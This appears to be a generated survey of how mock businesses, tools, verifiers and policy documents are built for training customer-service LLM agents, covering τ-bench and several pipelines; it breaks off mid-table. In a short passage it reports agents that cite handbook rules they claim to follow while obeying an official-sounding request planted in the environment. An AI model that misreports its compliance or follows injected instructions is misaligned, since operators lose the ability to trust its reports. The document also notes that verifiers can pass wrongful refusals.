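# Generated businesses and randomized policy documents for training language-model agents

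## What is a policy document, and why might an agent memorize it?

Many companies now use a language model to answer their customers. The model works as an agent, which means it talks with a customer over several turns and calls software tools to look up orders, change bookings or pay out refunds. The company writes the rules for the agent in a policy document, which covers, for example, who may have a refund, how to check a caller's identity and when to pass the conversation to a human. The agent usually receives this document at the start of every conversation. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that such documents can already reach about 50,000 tokens in real applications (a token is a word or a piece of one).

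Developers train these agents partly in simulated companies. Some use programs to generate many companies, while others keep one company and change its rules during training. Both aim to produce an agent that follows whatever policy document it receives, including one it never saw in training.

### A refund outside the rules

For example, the policy document for an invented kitchen goods shop might let customers get a refund within 30 days of delivery. From day 31 to day 90, the agent may offer store credit instead. The agent must get a clear yes from the customer before changing the shop's records.

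A customer writes that a kettle is too small and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order and finds that the kettle arrived 41 days ago. It replies that it can't refund an order after 30 days but can give store credit for the full price of $38. The customer accepts, and the agent calls the tool that books the credit. Both a cash refund and a flat refusal would have been wrong, because the customer was entitled to store credit.

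### The parts of an environment

To train or test an agent on such conversations, a developer needs an environment, which includes the rules, the records, the tools, someone to play the customer and a way to score the result. The best-known example is *τ-Bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the company Sierra. It has two domains, or lines of business: a retailer and an airline. The table compares the invented shop with the *τ-Bench* retailer.

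| Part | In the kitchen shop | In τ-bench's retail domain |
|---|---|---|
| Policy document | Refund until day 30, credit until day 90 | Returns only for delivered orders; money back to the original payment method or an existing gift card |
| Database | Customers, orders, credit balances | 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders |
| Tools | Look up an order, pay a refund, book a credit | 7 tools that change the database, 8 that do not |
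| User simulator | A language model playing the kettle buyer | GPT-4 playing a customer from a script hidden from the agent |
| Verifier | Code that checks for a $38 credit and no refund | Code that compares the final database with the correct one and searches the agent's replies for required facts |

Each tool has a schema, a machine-readable description of the tool's name, its arguments and their types. The agent sees the schemas and the policy document, but it can access the database only through the tools.

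Some τ-bench rules are built into the tools. For example, the tool returns an error if the agent tries to use a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile. Other rules exist only as text. The airline's document bars most cancellations of economy tickets more than 24 hours after booking unless the customer bought travel insurance, but the cancellation tool does not check this and will cancel the ticket anyway. The agent's use of the document matters most for rules like this.

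Each episode, a complete conversation from starting state to score, earns a reward r = r_action × r_output, where both factors are either 0 or 1. r_action is 1 only if the final database is identical to the correct one. r_output is 1 only if the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed, such as a price difference. The wording of the conversation can vary freely. Each task must therefore have exactly one right outcome, so Yao and colleagues revised the customers' scripts by hand and ran every retail task more than 40 times to find ambiguous ones.

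The method is objective and needs few resources, but it misses some mistakes. As Yao and colleagues point out, an agent that books a return without asking for confirmation breaks the rules but can still leave the database in the correct state. An agent that wrongly refuses to discuss a request also passes if the correct outcome was to change nothing. The answer key can also be wrong. *PolicyBank* (2026) cites audits that found answers in τ-bench's key that contradict the written policy.

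The benchmark also measures consistency with a score called pass^k, the chance that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. GPT-4o, the best model in the original tests, solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was under 25%.

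*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the retailer and the airline and adds a telecom company whose customers have tools of their own. The simulated customer can switch off airplane mode or read the phone's status bar, and the agent has to talk the customer through the repair. A program assembles the telecom tasks from small building blocks. Each block contains code that creates a fault, the tool calls that repair it, and an assertion, which tests the final state (for example, whether the phone has service again). Combining the blocks produced 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. The benchmark scores telecom tasks by these assertions alone, while the other two domains can still use the database comparison.

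Giving the customer tools also made the simulation more reliable. People who checked the conversations found user-simulator errors in 47% of airline episodes, 40% of retail episodes and 16% of telecom episodes. Most were harmless, but errors made the task impossible for the agent in 13%, 12% and 6% of episodes respectively. Some failures in these benchmarks are therefore caused by the simulated customer rather than by how the agent handles the policy document.

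### Two ways of training

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects example conversations, often from a stronger model, and trains the agent to imitate them. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the model, to minimize −log p(y\*|x), where x is the whole input, including the policy document, y\* is the reply in the example, and p is the probability the model assigns to that reply. The examples don't show what would have happened if the model had done something else.

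In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent makes its own attempts, the verifier scores them, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. One widely used method, GRPO, runs a group of attempts at the same task and compares each reward with the group's average. If every attempt gets the same reward, the agent learns nothing from that task. Developers commonly run a round of SFT first, because if the agent never succeeds, RL has no successful attempts to reinforce.

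### Why the reward does not separate reading from memorizing

Suppose a developer trains an agent only in the kitchen shop. Every episode starts with the same policy document, and the refund window is always 30 days. The agent might learn to find the window in the text and compare it with the delivery date. It could instead store the number 30 in its weights, so that its replies no longer depend on the text. In this report, "reading" means only that the agent's behavior changes in the right way when the text changes, and "memorizing" means that the behavior stays the same.

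Because the policy text never changes in training, the two agents give the same replies, reach the same final databases and earn the same rewards. SFT doesn't distinguish them either, since both can match the example replies equally well. A test on new customers of the same shop would also not reveal the difference.

If the shop then extends its refund window to 45 days, the customer who returns a kettle on day 41 is owed a refund. An agent that reads the current policy will pay it, but one that memorized the old policy will still offer store credit.

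Changes like this are routine. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes customer service at the food-delivery company Meituan, where staff can revise the operating procedures at any time, even while a version of the agent is in service. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) notes that in debt collection, every creditor turns the same laws into its own procedure and then keeps revising it.

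The clearest evidence that models memorize fixed instructions comes from a puzzle game. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) trained models to play Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training instructions always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". After SFT on answers alone, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved 98% of games. When the instructions gave the moves new names, such as 1 to 4, it solved none.

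The model might have failed only because the new names confused it. To test this, Lin and colleagues built a "fake" environment that showed the new instructions but scored answers by the old ones. Success went back up to 93%, which meant the model was still following the old rules even though they were no longer shown. Their explanation is that SFT had taught the model to treat the part of the input that never varied as irrelevant.

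RL seems to do less damage. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to navigate city streets with compass directions, then tested it with "left" and "right". Accuracy per step on the new commands was 80.8% before training, 1.3% after SFT and 91.8% after RL. This seems to conflict with the argument above, since the reward gave no more credit for reading than the SFT examples did. A plausible reason is that RL tends to change a model less, so it keeps its existing habit of following instructions. The protection is only partial. In Sokoban, the Qwen model that Lin and colleagues trained with RL won 90% of ordinary games and between 55% and 76% of games with renamed moves. SFT on examples with written-out reasoning also avoided the total collapse, winning 22% to 80% of the renamed games.

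Puzzles are very different from refund rules. The closest test with business-style documents is by Liu and colleagues, who wanted the agent to memorize. To shorten the input, they replaced the policy document with a short identifier and trained the rules into the weights. They then told the agent that parts of the policy had changed. After ordinary SFT, its success rate was zero regardless of the amount of training data. Even with a complete new document in the input, it scored at most 2%, compared with 53% for the same model before this training. A more elaborate training recipe reached 25% on partial changes and 8% on full replacement. These results show that stored rules can interfere badly with new ones. But the document was absent during this training, so the results don't show that an agent would memorize rules it could always read in the input.

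The measured harm is smaller in a production setting. In *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness*, the TaoLive AIGC LLM Team (2026) trained an agent for shopping livestreams on one fixed set of instructions and tools. Its average score was 89.5 with that set and 88.2 with altered versions, a loss of 1.3 points. But the alterations mostly renamed, reworded or reordered parts of the set without changing the task, so an agent with memorized rules would still have been right most of the time. The same training lowered the agent's score on IFEval, a general test of instruction following, by 7.7 points.

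### Guessing, and reading without obeying

An agent can also do well without reading or memorizing the policy if the rules are what anyone would expect. Yao and colleagues tested this by deleting the policy document from the agent's input. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 61.2% to 56.8% in retail, and from 33.2% to 10.8% in the airline domain, which has unusual rules on baggage and membership tiers. A high retail score is therefore weak evidence that an agent follows policy documents.

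Newer models still depend on the text for rules they would not guess. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), two models repeatedly rewrote the airline and retail documents of τ²-bench and lost some of the rules. GPT-6.1-Sol's pass rate fell from 72.6% to 18.9% when it used the documents it had rewritten thirty times. Restoring the lost rules that the model would not have guessed raised the rate to 37.8%, while restoring the other lost rules raised it only to 19.5%.

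An agent that finds the right rule may still not obey it. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark built around long sets of standing instructions, describes failed attempts in which the agent located the handbook, quoted it and cited the sections it claimed to have followed. In some of these attempts, the agent followed an official-sounding request inside the environment instead of the rule. The best model failed 63.8% of the tasks. Training that stops an agent from memorizing a policy document would not necessarily make it follow the policy.

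### Many businesses, or changing rules

A developer can discourage memorization in two broad ways. The first is to generate many businesses, each with its own database, tools and policy document. The second is to keep one business and change its rules between episodes by editing rule parameters, which are the values and switches inside a rule, such as the 30 in a 30-day window or whether store credit is offered.

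Generating new businesses and randomizing the rules within one business block different shortcuts, although every new business also brings new rules. If a language model invents a thousand shops and gives nearly all of them a 30-day refund window, because that is what shops usually have, the agent can still guess 30 and ignore the text. If the kitchen shop's window varies from 7 to 90 days, the agent has to look the number up. But it may still learn to rely on the names of that shop's tools, or on the refund rule always being in the same place, and then fail at an airline.

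Real businesses revise their rules over time, so their records already contain some variation. Jiang and colleagues train on conversations from several versions of Meituan's procedures and judge each conversation by the version in force at the time. However, when a study changes both the businesses and the rules, we can't tell from a better score which change produced it.

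## How can a program generate a whole mock business?

A generated business needs the same parts as the kitchen shop: records, tools, customers with requests, a way to score the result and, ideally, a policy document. Pipelines build these parts one after another and differ mainly in which part they build first. They also differ in how the tools work. In most pipelines, a tool is code that reads or changes a database, but in others a language model simulates the tool by writing a plausible reply to the agent's call.

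### Starting from existing tools

AgentScaler, a pipeline from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, starts from existing tools. For *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025) collected more than 30,000 APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another) from public collections and the lab's own repository. They removed the poor ones and rewrote some descriptions to state the exact inputs and outputs.

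The next step groups tools that could belong to one business. The program turns each tool's list of parameters P into a vector φ(P), and it links tools i and j if

sim(φ(P_i), φ(P_j)) > τ,

where sim is the cosine similarity of the two vectors and τ is a fixed threshold. Two tools that both take an order number and a customer ID will therefore tend to be linked. A standard clustering method then splits the network into groups of tools with many links among themselves. This produced more than 1,000 groups, which Fang and colleagues call domains. Matching parameters is a crude test, so a language model then goes through the pairs of tools in each group and corrects the links.

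Each group of tools gets one database schema, which defines the tables and fields based on the parameters of all the tools in the group. The pipeline then writes each tool as Python code that either reads from the database, such as to look up an order, or writes to it, such as to cancel one. Fang and colleagues inspected the output for τ-bench's own domains by hand and found the database structures and code very close to the official version, but they did not compare policy documents.

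*AutoForge* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2025), from the same lab, also starts from tool descriptions. It has only 10 environments, with 1,078 tasks, and focuses on making the tasks hard. A language model first decides which fields the database has, such as a project ID, and writes the Python code for the tools. The model fills in the values later, together with each task, so that the records match the request.

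### Starting from existing requests

A pipeline built from collected tools can only cover services that somebody has already described. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) started from requests instead. A language model went through two public collections of tool-use tasks, picked out the tasks that take place inside a system with records, and inferred what each system must be. A request to move a delivery to Friday, for example, might suggest a courier company with parcels and time slots.

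After removing near-duplicates, the model planned each system's records, rules and operations. It then wrote the system as a Python class, a unit of code that holds the records and has one function per tool. This produced 191 environments, averaging 18.6 tools and 4.6 rules each. The pipeline also wrote starting data and tasks for about 7,000 scenarios.

### One business from seed to finished task

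Agent World Model needs even less to begin with. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, gave it the names of 100 popular websites, and it produced 1,000 environments and 10,000 tasks. It works in the order a software team might, settling what users want before designing the database. An online shop goes through it like this:

1. A language model sees examples of websites and proposes new ones. A filter drops sites that mainly show content, such as news, because they have few records to change. The pipeline also drops near-duplicates and caps the number of shops, so that they don't crowd out other businesses.
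2. The model writes ten tasks for the shop, such as cancelling an order. Each task must include concrete details, such as a product ID, and must be possible through tools alone, without clicking through web pages. It also assumes that the user has already logged in.
3. The model derives the database from the tasks. To cancel an order, the shop needs a table of orders with a column for their status. The average environment has 18.5 tables.
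4. The model fills the tables with records that make every task possible. There must be an order to cancel, and a task that changes a product's stock needs a product with some stock left. The average is 129 records.
5. The model lists the tools with their arguments and types, and only then writes the code. Early trials had shown that writing everything at once often gave tools that didn't fit together. The average environment has 35 tools and almost 2,000 lines of Python.
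6. For each task, the model writes a verifier that compares the database before and after the agent's attempt. For the cancellation, it would check whether the right order changed its status.

During training, a language model makes the final judgment from the verifier's findings and the record of the attempt. It gives a reward of 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues describe an attempt in which an error in a tool call misled the agent into creating a duplicate of an existing event and adding a session to it. These later calls succeeded, so a judge that read only the conversation might have passed the attempt, but the verifier showed that the real event had not changed. The verifier can also report a failure when the environment itself is at fault, and the judge can correct this from the conversation.

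The finished shop has a tool for cancelling orders and a test of whether the agent cancelled the right one, but no document stating which orders a customer may cancel or until when. The agent never checks identity because every user is already logged in. It also receives the whole task at the start, so it doesn't have to ask a customer for details. Wang and colleagues left out tasks that the agent should refuse. The kettle case from the kitchen shop, where the agent had to turn down a refund and offer credit, could not occur here.

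### Composing tools from data types

*Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller, 2025) describes RandomWorld, a system that leaves less of the work to a language model. It starts from 73 hand-made types of data, such as month names, movie titles and hotel ratings. Each type has a generator, which produces a random example, and a recognizer, which tests whether a value belongs to the type. The program draws input and output types at random, and a language model suggests what a tool with those inputs and outputs might be. For instance, a tool that takes an address and returns a temperature could be a weather service.

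When an agent calls the tool, the program checks the inputs with the recognizers and draws the outputs from the generators. A price, for example, is a random number between 1 and 5,000. The program stores each output, so the same call always gives the same result. The generators ensure that outputs have the right type, but not that they make sense together. A hotel's price is unrelated to its rating, and the tools have no shared database to change. RandomWorld gives agents practice in chaining tools, but it doesn't really generate businesses.

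### Letting a language model play the tools

*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses almost no tool code. A language model divides a field such as retail into narrower areas, then invents tasks for each area and 10 to 14 tools for each task. For every tool, it writes only a specification, which lists the arguments, the possible error messages and the format of the reply. When an agent calls the tool, ordinary code checks the names and types of the arguments. A language model then reads the specification and notes on the current state, decides whether the call is allowed and writes the reply. For example, if the notes show that a flight is full, the reply should be that no seat is available.

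In this way, Castellani and colleagues made 6,800 environments in 100 fields. Some of the tools would be hard to code. One rates the lighting and composition of product photos, and a language model can make up a rating for a photo that doesn't exist. Coded businesses, by contrast, mostly create, read, update and delete records. But code would be better for the paper's main example, a calculator for option prices, because a few lines would compute the formula exactly and a language model could easily get it wrong.

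In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each task its own tools, about four on average. Their pipeline, SynthAgent, starts from a persona, a short description of a person such as an engineer with a database problem. A language model writes the steps this person would take and the tools they would need. It then rewrites the steps as a vague request and moves the details into notes that only the user simulator sees, so the agent has to ask for them. For example, one request is only for a weekly newsletter for an elderly resident, and the agent must find out from the user that the resident prefers recording voice messages to typing.

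The main weakness of this approach is inconsistent state. Once code has marked an order as cancelled, every later look-up will show it as cancelled, but a language model has to infer the order's status again for each reply. Lyu and colleagues reduce the problem by giving the simulator a list of earlier calls and replies for the same task. If a new call means the same as an old one, the simulator repeats the old reply. This makes different attempts at a task comparable, which matters in RL, but the method suits look-ups better than changes. If an agent checks an order, cancels it and checks it again, the second check is the same call as the first, but repeating the old reply would be wrong.

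Castellani and colleagues measured how often their simulated tools reply correctly. They had the language model imitate tools from ACEBench, a benchmark whose tools are real code, and its replies agreed with the code in 151 of 161 calls, or 94%. In a much larger test on their own tools, another language model judged 86% of the replies correct. The simulator handled 96% of calls with malformed arguments correctly, but only 84% of calls that broke one of the tool's documented rules and 83% of valid calls. In most of its mistakes, it returned an error for a valid call, and in 10% it let a forbidden call through.

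Such mistakes add up over a conversation. If each reply is correct 94% of the time and the errors are independent, all eight replies in an eight-call task are correct only about 61% of the time (0.94⁸).

Writing code costs little by comparison. Wang and colleagues paid about $57 per 100 environments, and Song and colleagues paid about $1 per environment plus 6 cents per scenario. Coded tools also run without a language-model call at every step. Wang and colleagues also trained agents on the same tasks and tools with GPT-5 simulating the tools, and those agents scored lower overall on all three outside benchmarks than agents trained with the code. The main argument for simulated tools is therefore how many kinds of tools they allow, since coded businesses are now cheap too.

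### Where the tasks come from

Many pipelines write the solution before the request. In AgentScaler, the program picks a random tool and follows the links to other tools until it reaches a dead end or a maximum length. It fills in the arguments, runs the calls on the database and records the final state. The pipeline then writes the customer's request to match, so each task has at least one known solution.

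Random walks tend to produce simple tasks, so AutoForge makes the tasks harder. It merges two sequences of calls, and a language model removes overlaps, such as looking up the same customer once by name and once by email. The model also inserts reasoning steps between the calls, such as adding up the prices of several items. RandomWorld chains tools whose types fit together, cuts every call that contributes nothing to the final answer, and then adds new calls until the chain is back to its intended length.

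Song and colleagues object that working backward from a sequence of calls often yields poor tasks, and that one sequence shouldn't count as the only right answer, because there are usually several ways to do a task. In EnvScaler, a language model looks at the starting data, the tools and the rules and writes a difficult task directly. It then breaks the task into K conditions and writes a check function f_k for each. The reward is the fraction of checks that the final state passes:

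reward = (1/K) Σ 1[f_k(S_final) = True],

where S_final is the final state and 1[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An agent that meets three of four conditions gets 0.75.

AutoForge also accepts different routes to a solution, because it compares only the final database with the correct one. AgentScaler does the same when a task changes the database. When a task only looks things up, every attempt leaves the database unchanged, so AgentScaler requires exactly the expected calls.

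EnvScaler and SynthAgent penalize a broken rule very differently. In EnvScaler, an agent that does everything the customer wants but breaks one rule might lose only one check's share of the reward, or nothing if no check covers that rule. In SynthAgent, each task has a list of subgoals, questions the agent must ask the user, and forbidden behaviors. A language model scores the attempt against the list, and any forbidden behavior sets the whole reward to zero.

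Working backward from successful calls also produces only tasks in which the agent should carry out the request, because the calls succeeded when the pipeline ran them. Agents trained only on these tasks get no practice in refusing requests that the policy forbids.

A refund task from SynthTools shows how convincing a generated task can be and where it goes wrong. In SynthTools, a language model proposes a chain of tools and turns each one into a small task, which an agent must solve before the pipeline moves on to the next. In this example, a customer is returning two products with defective screens. The agent has to register the return, check the customer's eligibility, mark the return as approved, send an email, restock the products, calculate a refund of $649.48 including tax, pay it and enter it in the accounts. The arithmetic is right, and a real shop might well follow these steps in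 this order.

The customer asked for an exchange, but the correct final state includes a refund and has both defective products back in stock. An agent that objected to the refund or the restocking would fail the task. The return policy appears only as an identifier, "POLICY-2023-RETURN", which the agent passes to an eligibility tool. The agent therefore practices calling the right tool at the right time, but not reading the rule and applying it.

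### Removing broken tools and impossible tasks

RandomWorld has the strictest filter. A language model rates each tool's plausibility from 1 to 5, and the program discards tools rated below 4. This removes about 89% of the candidates, perhaps because random combinations of types rarely make a sensible tool. A language model then tries to solve each task from its instruction, given only the necessary tools in the right order. About 60% of the environments remain after this test and the removal of duplicates.

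In SynthTools, a judge model examines 8 to 10 test calls for each tool, and the pipeline drops tools with more than one wrong reply. This filtering reduced the collection from 85,447 tools to 73,883, a loss of about 14%. When the pipeline later builds tasks, it checks that the agent can find every argument it needs in the request or in an earlier reply, and it rewrites steps that fail.

EnvScaler tests its coded tools with two language models. The first is given the current records but not the code, and makes both sensible calls and deliberately bad ones, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. The second uses the code, the tool's reply and the change in the records to judge whether the tool worked properly. After 100 rounds, the pipeline drops environments in which fewer than 85% of the calls passed. This testing makes up about three quarters of each environment's cost.

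Agent World Model mainly tests whether its code runs. If a part fails, a language model receives a summary of the error and tries again, up to five times. Success rates were 88% for databases, 88% for sample data and 87% for environment code. The pipeline tolerates errors in up to 10% of the tables or records, and if every attempt at a part fails, it keeps the best attempt.

Code that runs can still be wrong. Wang and colleagues had two language models inspect 100 environments from each of the two pipelines:

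| Measure | Agent World Model | EnvScaler |
|---|---|---|
| Environments with at least one bug | 74% to 83% | 83% to 88% |
| Bugs per environment | 2.7 to 4.1 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| Tasks blocked by faults | 12% to 14% | 47% to 57% |

The ranges show the two judges' verdicts. Wang and colleagues built one of the two pipelines, so the comparison isn't neutral, and many of the bugs affect only unusual inputs. Still, the last row is striking because EnvScaler's environments had all passed its own test. A likely reason is that EnvScaler tests tools one call at a time, before it writes any tasks, so the test can find a faulty tool but not a task that no series of calls could complete. Agent World Model avoids some of these impossible tasks by writing the tasks first and building the tools and records around them.

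A better code-writing model doesn't necessarily eliminate bugs. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, at least 99% of the databases, sample data and environment code ran, but 89% of the environments still had a bug.

Impossible tasks are also hard to tell from difficult ones. Depending on their size, agents never solved 24% to 28% of Agent World Model's tasks during training. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks are challenging. Since their judges found 12% to 14% of tasks blocked, some of the unsolved ones were probably impossible.

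Other pipelines filter the agent's attempts, either in addition to the environments or instead of them. AgentScaler removes garbled or repetitive conversations. Of the rest, it keeps those that leave the database in the correct final state, or that make the correct calls if the task only looks things up. It keeps conversations in which the agent recovered from a tool error, so that the trained agent learns to handle errors. SynthAgent has a stronger model attempt each task four times and drops the task if too many of the planned steps are left undone. AutoForge uses a language model to find attempts in which the simulated customer gave wrong information, and leaves them out of training. Without this step, rewards began to fall late in training because the agent was penalized for the customer's mistakes.

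### Which pipelines write a policy document?

None of the seven pipelines is described as writing a full policy document like those in τ-bench.

| Pipeline | Starts from | Tool replies come from | Output | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentScaler, Fang and colleagues | Over 30,000 APIs | Code | Over 1,000 domains | None described |
| AutoForge, Cai and colleagues | Tool descriptions | Code | 10 environments, 1,078 tasks | None described |
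| EnvScaler, Song and colleagues | Existing tasks | Code | 191 environments, about 7,000 scenarios | About five per environment |
| Agent World Model, Wang and colleagues | 100 website names | Code | 1,000 environments, 10,000 tasks | None described |
| RandomWorld, Sullivan and colleagues | 73 data types | Random draws | 12,000 small environments | None described |
| SynthTools, Castellani and colleagues | 100 fields | Language model | 6,800 environments, 79,925 tasks | Limits on single tools |
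| SynthAgent, Lyu and colleagues | Personas | Language model | 15,096 tasks | Forbidden behavior for each task |

EnvScaler comes closest to generating a whole mock business. It adds its rules to a description of the environment, which the agent receives at the start of each task. The language model that writes the tools also receives the rules and has to make the code consistent with them. Where the code enforces a rule, an agent that tries to break it gets an error and can correct itself without having read the description. EnvScaler therefore probably produces few rules that, like the cancellation rule of τ-bench's airline, exist only as text.

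SynthAgent's restrictions are closer to a policy in this respect. In the newsletter task, the agent must not transcribe a voice message longer than 90 seconds, and it also breaks the rule if it fails to ask how long the message is. Restrictions change from task to task, so an agent gains little by memorizing them. But each one concerns only one tool in one task. An agent with a real policy document has to find the rule that applies among many that don't, and often has to combine several, as the kitchen shop's agent did with the refund window, the store credit and the customer's consent.

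## How can a policy document be generated so that compliance can be checked automatically?

A language model can easily write pages of plausible rules for an invented company. Checking whether an agent followed them is harder, because RL requires scoring many thousands of conversations, far more than people could read.

Two pipelines give each rule two forms, a sentence for the agent and code for the computer. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts with the sentences. A language model writes a whole policy document and then translates its rules into database code. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) starts with rule templates that already contain the code and fills in the details for each business.

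### From a seed to an enforced policy

LOGIGEN, from Baidu and Tsinghua University, divides the work among three roles, all filled by versions of the model DeepSeek-V3.2. The first, the Architect, receives a seed, which is a short description of a business with a few rules. One seed describes a travel portal for company employees and has five rules, including that flights over $1,000 need a manager's approval and that only directors and above may fly business class.

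The Architect works in four stages:

1. It plans where the decisions should be hard, such as rules with several conditions, permissions that depend on rank, and steps that nobody can undo.
2. It writes the policy document. For the travel portal, the five rules grow into a document of several pages with procedures for six kinds of transaction. The Architect adds limits on the number of flights and hotels per trip, refund rules, and a ban on managers approving their own trips.
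3. It designs the database tables, nine in this case, for employees, flight bookings, approvals and so on.
4. It writes triggers, which are pieces of code that the database runs by itself whenever a record changes. Some triggers run before the change and can reject it. Others run afterwards and do the bookkeeping, such as opening an approval request when someone books an expensive flight.

After each stage, another model compares the result with the previous stage's output, and the pipeline runs the database code to check that it works. If either check fails, the Architect receives an error report and tries again. The triggers take the most rounds, about ten on average. The Architect succeeds 68.5% of the time, at an average cost of 1.22 yuan (roughly 17 US cents).

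For each table, the agent gets a tool for looking up records and, where the policy allows it, tools for adding and changing them. No tool deletes records, so the agent cancels a booking by changing its status.

### Starting one step from a limit

Random records rarely test a rule. If guests may have at most three bookings and most have none, an agent that ignores the limit will almost never break it. The second role, the Set Designer, therefore fills the database with records close to the limits. Where a rule sets a maximum of N, the records start at N−1. Where a rule has no number, the Set Designer looks for a situation in which one more valid action would make the rule apply. In the kitchen shop, it might create many kettles that arrived almost 30 days ago.

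The Set Designer also adds tempting but wrong options, near-equivalents that the agent has to tell apart, and irrelevant records that make searching harder. Some of the customers it creates want things that don't fit their situation, and others have few permissions.

Starting customers near a limit exposes an agent's wrong belief about the rule. An agent that thinks the maximum is four, when it is three, makes a mistake only with customers who already have three bookings. But if nearly every environment started at N−1, an agent could learn a new shortcut, that one more booking always works and two never do, whatever limit the document sets. Starting some customers further from the limit would prevent this.

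### Finding a task and its answer

The third role, the Explorer, consists of two models in conversation, one playing a consultant who can read the policy document and use the tools, and the other playing a client. The consultant looks at the database and lists what is currently possible, and the client picks a goal. The client then behaves as a customer would, for example by asking for the cheapest option or changing their mind. If a trigger rejects a call, the consultant explains the problem and suggests an alternative.

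When they finish, the pipeline saves the database as the target state. It then rewrites the conversation as a script for the user simulator, leaving out the tool names, internal identifiers and solution. In the travel portal's script, a director wants a backup business-class flight for under $500. The director must pretend to forget to mention a backup hotel until the flight is booked.

Each task therefore has at least one known solution, as in the pipelines that work backward from a series of calls. But Zeng and colleagues point out that in tasks made backward, a rule rarely prevents the customer from getting what they want.

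Each finished task is a package of five things:

D = ⟨P, I, E, s_origin, s_target⟩

P is the policy document, I is the user simulator's script, and E is the environment, which includes the tables, triggers and tools. The last two are the starting database and the target database, s_target. The agent receives P and the tools, but not I or s_target.

Zeng and colleagues report more than 2,000 environments, each with its own policy document, tables and tools. Each environment has about ten tasks, for a total of just over 20,000 in 8 core domains, including travel, retail, healthcare and finance. They rate the difficulty of only 10,000 of these tasks: 51 simple, 6,161 intermediate and 3,788 advanced.

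### From database rows to a reward

LOGIGEN scores an attempt by counting the rows in which two databases differ:

DIFF(a, b) = Σ_T |rows(T, a) △ rows(T, b)|

The sum runs over all tables T, and △ selects the rows that occur in only one of the two databases. A missing or extra row adds 1. A row with a wrong value adds 2, because the wrong and right versions each occur in only one database. The count excludes automatic ID numbers and timestamps, which can differ between equally good attempts.

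The basic reward is binary, as in τ-bench. R_final is 1 if DIFF(s_final, s_target) = 0, and 0 otherwise. But a long task can fail at the last step, and a reward of 0 doesn't show which steps were good. LOGIGEN therefore also calculates a proximity score after every turn t:

P_t = 1 − min(DIFF(s_t, s_target), Δ₀) / (Δ₀ + ε)

Here Δ₀ is the difference between the starting database and the target, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The score is about 0 at the start and 1 at the target. The dense reward, so called because the agent gets one at every turn, is the change in this score:

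r_t = P_t − P_{t−1} if the call succeeds, and r_t = −λ if a trigger rejects it,

where λ is a fixed penalty.

For example, an invented hotel lets each guest have at most three open bookings for its restaurant and spa. Before the database adds a booking, a trigger counts the guest's open bookings and rejects the new one if there are already three. A guest has two, a sauna session and a wine tasting. She asks for two more, a dinner and a massage, and is willing to give up the sauna if necessary.

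In the target database, the dinner and the massage are new rows, and the sauna booking has changed from open to cancelled. Δ₀ is therefore 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. With λ set to 0.1 and ε ignored, an agent that doesn't think about the limit might proceed as follows:

| Call | Response | DIFF from target | Proximity | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | | 4 | 0 | |
| Book dinner | Accepted, now three open | 3 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
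| Book massage | Rejected, limit is three | 3 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| Cancel sauna | Accepted, now two open | 1 | 0.75 | +0.50 |
| Book massage | Accepted, now three open | 0 | 1 | +0.25 |

The final database matches the target, so the binary reward is 1. The dense rewards add up to 0.90. An agent that applied the limit from the start would ask the guest what to give up, cancel the sauna and then make both bookings. Its binary reward would also be 1, but its dense rewards would add up to 1.00 because it would avoid the 0.10 penalty.

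If the agent cancelled the wine tasting instead of the sauna after the rejection, DIFF would rise from 3 to 5. The formula caps DIFF at 4, so proximity would fall to 0 and the reward for that call would be −0.25.

In training, LOGIGEN uses these numbers to adjust GRPO. Ordinary GRPO gives every turn of an attempt the same credit, called the advantage, so a mistake in a successful attempt earns as much credit as the good steps. LOGIGEN's version adds any negative dense reward to the credit for that turn:

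A_it = A_i + min(r_t, 0),

where A_i is the advantage of the whole attempt i. Zeng and colleagues found that agents learned faster this way, especially the smaller of their two models. But the penalty doesn't necessarily discourage a rejected call. If the attempt at the hotel had an advantage of 0.8, the rejected booking would still get 0.7, and training would still make it more likely. To discourage the call, λ would have to be larger than the advantage.

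### Rules from templates

The generated shops of Agent World Model have tools and records but no policy document. Shang and colleagues added rules to them to make a dataset called PolicyGym. Each rule comes from a template such as "Each [operation] must not exceed [limit]". To fill it in, the pipeline picks a tool that transfers money, finds the argument that holds the amount, and sets a limit of $500. The template includes code that compares the amount in a call with the limit. PolicyGym has ten families of such rules:

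| Rule family | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Time windows | No transfers between 21:00 and 05:00 |
| Backdating | No entries dated more than 30 days back |
| Amount limits | No transfer above $500 |
| Own-record access | Users may touch only their own records |
| Restricted tables | No direct changes to the audit log |
| Protected identifiers | No manual changes to accounts numbered below 1,000 |
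| Data residency | No records with a forbidden region |
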